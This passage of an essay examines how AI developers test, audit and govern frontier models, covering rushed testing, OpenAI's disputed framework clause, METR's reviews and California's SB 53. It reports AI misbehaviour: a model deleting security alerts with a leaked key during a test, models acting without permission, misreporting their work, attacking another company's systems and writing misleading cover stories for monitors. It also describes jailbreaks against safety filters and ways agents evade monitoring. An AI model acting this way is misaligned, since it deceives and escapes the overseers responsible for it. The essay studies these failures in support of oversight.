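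Finally, testers may have to start before the model is finished. From December 2025 to January 2026, testers at OpenAI's request attacked a new hacking filter for GPT-5.3-Codex using two earlier models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI said that the newer model might change some results, "but likely not significantly". This is plausible because the filter was a separate program, but OpenAI based this prediction about the released product on tests with earlier models.

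### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that some of its safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of the testing team said the tests took one week, which was enough time to complete them, but conceded that the schedule had been squeezed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

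In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some people testing the upcoming o3 had less than a week. Former staff also complained that OpenAI tested earlier snapshots of its models instead of the versions it released.

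OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the snapshots were basically identical to the released models. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Automation is a fair answer to part of the complaint, because a company with enough computers can run 3,000 automated trials overnight, and staff who have tested five similar models don't need to redesign everything. It is a weaker answer to the GPT-4 tester's point, because automated tests check only for problems somebody has already thought of. Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources, and neither described anyone falsifying a result. The GPT-4o account is better supported, because a member of OpenAI's testing team confirmed the single week of testing.

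Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its framework, which called for tests that could keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment", supplemented by occasional deeper studies. Model releases have since become more frequent. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and was by then preparing another for October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

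OpenAI's reports only partly disclose how much testing such models get. The GPT-5.3-Codex card gives the number of attempts behind many of its results. For example, OpenAI gave the model 16 tries at each of 15 simulated network break-ins and counted a scenario as passed if at least one try succeeded. This is much better than a single try, but a model with a 5% chance of success per try would still fail all 16 about 44% of the time. The card does not state how many days anyone had with the finished model.

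It does give the hours that people spent attacking the new filter: 3,526, or about a month's work for 22 people. They spent 1,375 of those hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and found six that worked on every sample request and 14 that worked on most. OpenAI decided that these did not have to delay the launch, because it had other safeguards and would fix the gaps later. AISI needed only about ten hours to find its own jailbreak. The two tests used different standards of success, but OpenAI also noticed that its more skilled attackers succeeded sooner, so readers can learn little from the total hours without knowing how skilled the attackers were.

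Developers sometimes expand testing instead of shortening it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. The company slowed the release and expanded safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed clause

A company can complete its tests, accept the results, and still avoid the consequences by interpreting its own rules narrowly. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of something close to this in February 2026.

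OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity. A High model removes an obstacle to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had met OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. The company therefore applied safeguards against misuse by customers.

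OpenAI's framework lists a second kind of safeguard for High models, to protect against misalignment when the company uses them internally on a large scale. A model that is good at hacking might get around the software that confines and monitors it. OpenAI was monitoring GPT-5.3-Codex internally, but not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough for the report that the framework requires.

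OpenAI said it did not need to. It wrote in a system card note that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the second kind of safeguard only when a High model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. Each side has some support in the 2025 framework.

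| Part of the framework | What it contains | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy | The critics' |
| Description of the risk, in the next column | A warning about hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment report if a model is High in any category | Either |
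| Arguments that a misalignment report may use | The model cannot carry out tasks autonomously | The critics' |

The last row is awkward for OpenAI because, if a report can argue that a model lacks autonomy, the framework seems to expect reports even for models that lack it. OpenAI could have made its case in such a report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

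Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on proxy tests of related abilities, such as completing tasks at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

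The other evidence is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests, which required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated break-ins.

OpenAI also resolved two uncertainties about the model in opposite ways, assuming that it had High-level hacking ability but lacked long-range autonomy. The first assumption led to safeguards that OpenAI had spent months preparing. Assuming that the model had long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not yet have.

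None of this proves bad faith. OpenAI may have originally meant the rule the way it now interprets it, and it published the note and disclosed the weakness of its monitoring, which let outsiders object. But it announced its interpretation in the same document as the release, when any other reading would have put the company in breach. An organization that discovers an ambiguity at that point will find it hard to judge it fairly, even if its staff are sincere.

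The Midas Project alleges that the release broke SB 53, the California law that holds developers to their published frameworks. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the state's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

The concern behind the clause looked less theoretical after the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Those models did not include GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't settle the dispute. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it had introduced an alignment test that could block a model from internal use.

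### Deciding which models a rule covers

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article by Gallagher, describes two other companies that appear to have avoided a rule by deciding that it did not cover a particular model.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. One such score is far weaker evidence of cheating than New York's cluster of exam scores at the pass mark. But it would be useful to know how many versions xAI tested, and whether it would have accepted 51%, which is hardly distinguishable from 49% on a test of 1,000 questions.

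Google has promised new safety tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing tests applied. It then added that it had also run further safety tests, but it published no results from them. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model. Google has not confirmed this.

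### Rules that depend on rivals

Some frameworks allow a developer to weaken its safeguards because of what a competitor does. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has included a clause allowing this when another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

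Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. The exception could apply earlier than OpenAI's, and Anthropic did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

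A reasonable argument supports both clauses. If terrorists can already get help from one company's unprotected model, strict safeguards on another company's equally capable model will inconvenience honest customers and prevent little harm. But the argument fails if the second model is more capable, and the company that wants to relax its rules is also the one judging whether it is.

The clauses also allow the least careful company to set the level of protection for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attacks and a rival releases a model whose safeguards block 60%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. Other companies with such a clause could cite the same rival to weaken their own safeguards. The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends largely on how strictly OpenAI applies it.

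### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, saying that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, gave a reason more directly relevant to cheating. He wrote that the old rule had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the abilities in question. If a model had crossed a threshold, the company could have been forced into a ruinous delay while its rivals kept going. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His account is still unusually good evidence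 that the pressure exists, because he worked on the policy and had no obvious interest in saying so, but it does not show that any result was wrong.

The change also has a serious defence. If a bad result no longer forces a delay, a developer has much less to gain from making the result look better than it is. Staff can report it without delaying the release, and the published assessment should become more accurate. This reasoning is consistent with Campbell's law, which holds that a measure becomes more prone to corruption the more it is used to make decisions. The drawback is that the company may accurately describe a danger and release the model anyway.

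Replacing the automatic pause with a more honest assessment may be a good trade if customers, regulators or Anthropic's own board act on that assessment. If nobody does, the company has removed the temptation to cheat by giving up the pause and putting nothing in its place.

Gallagher is more suspicious, partly because just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with the law and left its detailed promises in a voluntary policy that it could change. OpenAI now also has two documents: the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, and the *Preparedness Framework* describes its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A company might do this to escape its promises, or because its lawyers won't let it publish an ambitious goal if missing it could bring a fine.

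### When changing a rule is honest

Developers set thresholds for abilities that no model has yet, so some thresholds will turn out to be too high or too low. A company that never revised its tests would now be relying on tasks that every model solves. OpenAI, for example, has dropped hacking tasks that proved trivial and added harder ones, which makes its results more informative.

Even an honest correction can make a model look safer. In one simulated break-in, GPT-5.3-Codex had to steal a file without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but then found a key that OpenAI's staff had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and took the file. OpenAI fixed the mistake and reran the test. The model failed the rerun, and that is the result recorded in the system card. The correction was justified because the scenario was supposed to test something else, but real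 companies also leave keys in logs, and OpenAI called the trick "realistic". OpenAI described the episode, so readers can judge the correction, and it did not affect the model's High rating.

Timing is the best guide to whether a revision is honest. The executives in the nerve-agent example raised their limit only after seeing the count of 30. Suppose instead that chemists had objected months earlier that 15 of the 200 requests were ordinary textbook questions. Removing them would be reasonable, and if the model had helped with 12 of those 15, its count would fall to 18. The company could make the same correction after seeing the result, but it would then have to show that it would have examined the test as closely if the model had passed. It could also publish both numbers, 30 under the old test and 18 under the new one, with the reason for the change. This takes almost no effort, so a company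 that refuses gives people reason to be suspicious.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two respects. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

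Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If she meant this literally, the model failed narrowly, which is the situation in which students in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment cheated most. OpenAI had a finished product, a launch planned within weeks, and test results that were a matter of degree. It could have repeated the tests or found a reason to doubt them, but it cancelled the launch. This is the clearest known case of an AI developer putting an alignment test result ahead of its schedule.

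Circumstances made this easier than usual. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks before, so it lost less by going without GPT-6.1 than it would have with no new model to sell. After the attack on Hugging Face, another incident would have been very damaging. GPT-6 Astra also provided a clear standard of comparison, since it is hard to argue that a model is honest enough when the one released weeks earlier was more honest.

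OpenAI had already accepted other delays that summer. It paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back certain larger training runs until stricter security was in place, restarting one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI announced a pause, that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public. The simplest models of a race would not predict that OpenAI would slow down while its closest competitor did not, though two weeks is a short pause.

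### Doubts among the staff

Some employees do not expect such restraint to last. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the November Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of these models said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought the executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

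OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

The anonymous sources mostly described a fear about future decisions. Mills does not report that anyone falsified a test, shortened one or reinterpreted a threshold. The article is better evidence that staff feel commercial pressure than that the pressure has changed any result. In September, a researcher named Marks similarly told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and that the most senior employees worry most.

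Mills's sources also said that some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This would make hurried testing more dangerous, because testers need more time to establish what such a model is really doing, and a quick check is more likely to miss problems.

Both companies are discussing a proposal to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. This would avoid any threshold that applies only to a release, but as Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The disputed clause in OpenAI's framework was one of the few written rules about internal use, and OpenAI had interpreted it narrowly nine months earlier.

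## Independent testing and audits

Most of what outsiders know about rushed tests and reinterpreted thresholds comes from anonymous employees or the developers' own reports. Independent testers could supply better evidence if they have enough access to find problems and no reason to hide them. But auditors often depend on the organizations they examine, and the best evidence of how this affects their honesty comes from an experiment in India.

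### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires industrial plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid a private auditor. The auditor measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and the readings went to the state regulator. An auditor who reported violations risked losing the customer to a more lenient competitor.

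Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The others kept the old rules. The experiment lasted two years and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could not pick a lenient one.
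2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of negotiating with the plant.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, much as New York's exam scores clustered at the pass mark. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest people.

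The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical difference between a plant and the average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations.

Rechecking even a small share of readings can deter lying. If engineers recheck one reading in five at random, they have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of rechecking at least one of ten that an auditor falsified.

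The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because plants in the treatment group got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks together. Pay for accuracy started a year later, when the auditors also had more experience with the new system, so comparing the two years does not isolate the effect of the pay. A government that copied only the random assignment might get much less honest audits.

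It was also easier to reward accuracy in Gujarat than it would be in AI, because an engineer with the right instruments could check a pollution reading. A tester can also check a model's virology score, but no repeat measurement can check an auditor's opinion that the risk of catastrophe is low. Even if no catastrophe happens, that doesn't show the opinion was accurate, because the auditor may have been lucky.

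### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and office space, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

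METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures, according to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026). METR can tell the public about the redactions and whether it thinks they were justified, but not what was removed.

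| | Gujarat's normal system | Gujarat's experiment | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors |
| Who repeats the auditor's work | Nobody regularly | Independent engineers | Nobody regularly |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year | Reputation |
| Who sees the findings | The regulator | The regulator | The public, after redactions |

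The arrangement solves the problem of developers paying their evaluators better than the problem of developers choosing them. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free use of their models. It also reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can risk losing a developer's goodwill. But Anthropic chose METR and could choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which writes biological tests, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's position is more awkward because it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies.

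Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a government agency with legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them.

Employee-like access can also help testers confirm which model they are testing. An outsider who sends requests over the internet can't tell whether the developer has connected the version it plans to sell. With inside access, METR's staff could check that the tested version has the same digital fingerprint as the one serving customers. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files, and it would differ if anyone had changed the model. The staff would also have to check the filters around the model, since a developer can change these without changing the model itself.

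### Government testers

Government institutes don't profit from sales of the models they test, and some of their staff can use classified information about weapons. The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models before release under voluntary agreements. The American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

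Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can withhold a model or provide it too late for thorough testing. An institute that embarrasses a company might get less access next time. The developer also often reports the results. AISI's findings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, appeared in the companies' system cards.

AISI has nevertheless published findings that a developer would not welcome. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a hacking test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and tested it without its usual safeguards against hacking. This setup was a sensible way to learn what the model tends to do, but the result does not show how often the version sold to customers would do the same.

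### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Besides system cards for individual models, Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that the danger from its models as a whole is acceptable. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe.

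Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

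When an outside reviewer agrees with a developer that a model is safe, the reason matters as much as the agreement. If the model is safe because its safeguards are strong, a more capable successor with the same safeguards may be safe too. But a conclusion based on the model's limited ability to do harm stops holding as models improve, which they currently do every few months.

The METR reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of a system card could not have discovered this, because the card contains only the evidence the developer chose to publish.

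This review took place under older, weaker terms than those Anthropic announced five days before METR published it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had found similar weaknesses in an earlier report on the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also doubted that such a small survey provided much evidence about risk. The miscount may well have been an honest error, but finding it required someone to compare Anthropic's summary with the underlying answers. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because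 of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

### A number just under two

METR's next assessment, in November 2026, shows how a true statement about a figure close to a round number can leave a misleading impression. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

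In Anthropic's defence, its private report also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was probably true. But the statement did not show how close the estimate was, and the comparison mattered for the company's own rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known that there was doubt about whether the models had crossed it.

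METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of the new access. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but a company with something to hide could also give it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

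### Finding problems before the auditor arrives

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find problems itself. After models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

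Assembling a complete set of records for someone else exposed a gap in Anthropic's own count of incidents. The company might have found the missing transcripts anyway, but compiling complete records is a different task from searching them for problems.

METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their AI agents. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization. The testers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most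 capable models. An incident count from before that change would have left out any incidents during those runs.

### A proposal for regular audits

Independent testing and audits are recent and uneven. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but could not edit its conclusions. Published research gets even less checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack on its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person classified the papers.

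In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose regular third-party audits of AI developers, in which auditors with access to non-public evidence check the company's safety claims. The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can do harm before its release and a safeguard can fail through poor management. The auditors would choose their own tests and measures. The board and senior executives would get the full report, and the public would get a version without sensitive details. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it holds and would expire if those conditions changed.

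The proposal has four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much an audit can prove:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a minimum for advanced AI in general.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a review of the whole organization. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
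- **Level 3** would take still fewer of the company's statements for granted, but auditors don't yet have the methods for it.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any deception large enough to matter. This is also not yet possible.

No current audit can rule out organizational cheating by a determined developer. Around the time of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR conceded that its practices would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review. An audit that relies on the company's documents could miss a forged survey, even though it can find errors such as a miscounted survey answer.

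Brundage and colleagues recommend several measures that resemble the Gujarat reforms. They want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. A body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, would do some of what Gujarat's engineers did and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

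Many of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that would gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to examine the details carefully, although audits would be hard to design without the people who carry them out.

### Cost, secrecy, staff and access

Auditors cost little compared with delay. The developer in the invented example, which loses $10 million for each day it waits, would lose the equivalent of METR's $71 million in new commitments in about a week. The larger costs of an audit are the time of the developer's own engineers and any delay to a release while the auditors finish. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than checks on a single model at its launch. Periodic assessments would also avoid some of the delay, because auditors who already know the company's systems have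 less to learn before each release.

Sharing secrets with auditors gives attackers more places to steal them from. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Having auditors work on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices should reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements.

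Qualified evaluators are also scarce. They have to understand how models are trained, how tests go wrong and how a model might deceive its testers, and AI companies want to hire the same people. At a conference covered by EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that testers use inconsistent methods, which makes their results difficult to compare. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

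The new terms do least to answer the objection that METR is not independent of the developers it evaluates. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

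In reviews published in October and November, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and, in one case, disputed how Anthropic had described a key number. This is evidence that METR is not too friendly to criticize the company. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and readers cannot know whether METR softened or withheld other criticisms. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A law guaranteeing access would address these concerns far better than a company's promise.

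### Secret tests, spot checks and checks after release

Auditors also have to decide what to check. No single method would catch every kind of inflation in the nerve-agent example.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test | Training on the 200 known requests, or a filter that recognizes them | A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test |
| Rerun of published results | Altered grades and invented numbers | Training on the test, because the model will pass again |
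| Test through an ordinary customer account | A released version that differs from the tested one | Abilities that safeguards hide, and models kept for internal use |
| Review of internal records | Abandoned tests, unreported versions and late changes to the limit | Decisions that nobody wrote down |

A secret test works only while it stays secret, and a developer can save and train on any requests that a tester sends to a model on the developer's computers. The tester can instead run the model in a secure environment where the developer can't see the requests, or write new requests for each test. New requests should be about as difficult as the old ones, or a drop in the score will be as hard to interpret as it was for the safety classifiers.

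Spot checks take less work than repeating every test, but random selection will probably miss a single inflated result, even an important one. Suppose a system card has 40 results and an auditor reruns four, chosen at random after publication. The auditor has a 61% chance of rerunning at least one inflated result if the developer inflated eight, but only a 10% chance if it inflated one. The auditor should always rerun the results that determined whether the developer could release the model, especially those near a threshold, and choose the rest at random. Atlanta's investigators similarly used erasure counts to decide where to look.

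After a release, a tester can buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat the tests, much as researchers tested rented Volkswagens on ordinary roads. Using several accounts under different names would make it harder for the developer to recognize the tester. Repeating the tests every few weeks would also catch a developer that weakened its safeguards after good reviews, for example because customers complained about refusals. Testers don't need the developer's permission for these checks, which makes them the best protection against an auditor losing its access.

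A tester who asks a model for help with nerve agents looks like a criminal, and the developer may close the account. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which are legal protections for outsiders who test models in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow good testing practice, so that an attacker could not escape liability by claiming to be an auditor.

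## Legal penalties and whistleblowers

A developer that publishes an inflated safety result may be breaking the law. The United States has no federal statute on false claims about an AI model's safety, so prosecutors rely on a few new state laws and on older rules against misleading consumers.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its strictest duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic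 risk and the results, which can go in a system card.

The law bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without supervision, or escapes control. The ban would therefore cover an inflated safety score for nerve agents, but probably not one for child safety.

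A false statement is excused if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A false statement caused by a misconfigured test would often meet both conditions. A director who told staff not to check the grading software would have trouble claiming good faith. A grader who sincerely read every ambiguous answer as harmless acted in good faith, but the company could still be liable if publishing the resulting count was unreasonable. Prosecutors therefore don't always have to prove that someone meant to deceive.

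The good-faith exception applies only to statements. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation, and good faith does not excuse it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance if the company sincerely believed its reading of the ambiguous clause. But if a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincerity could at most reduce the penalty for breaking the clause.

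Some of the five methods in the nerve-agent example would be easier to prosecute than others. A count of 18 published after changing the grades is plainly false. The filter, the training on the test and the choice of the best version all produce real counts, so the state would have to show that publishing them without explanation was misleading. Raising the limit from 20 to 35 might be legal, because developers set their own thresholds and can change them if they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

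Only California's attorney general can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million each. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The penalties fall on the company, so a manager who ordered the cheating would not have to pay. Investigators may get more help from a rule that requires a company to explain why it redacted part of a published document and to keep the full version for five years.

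### Europe and New York

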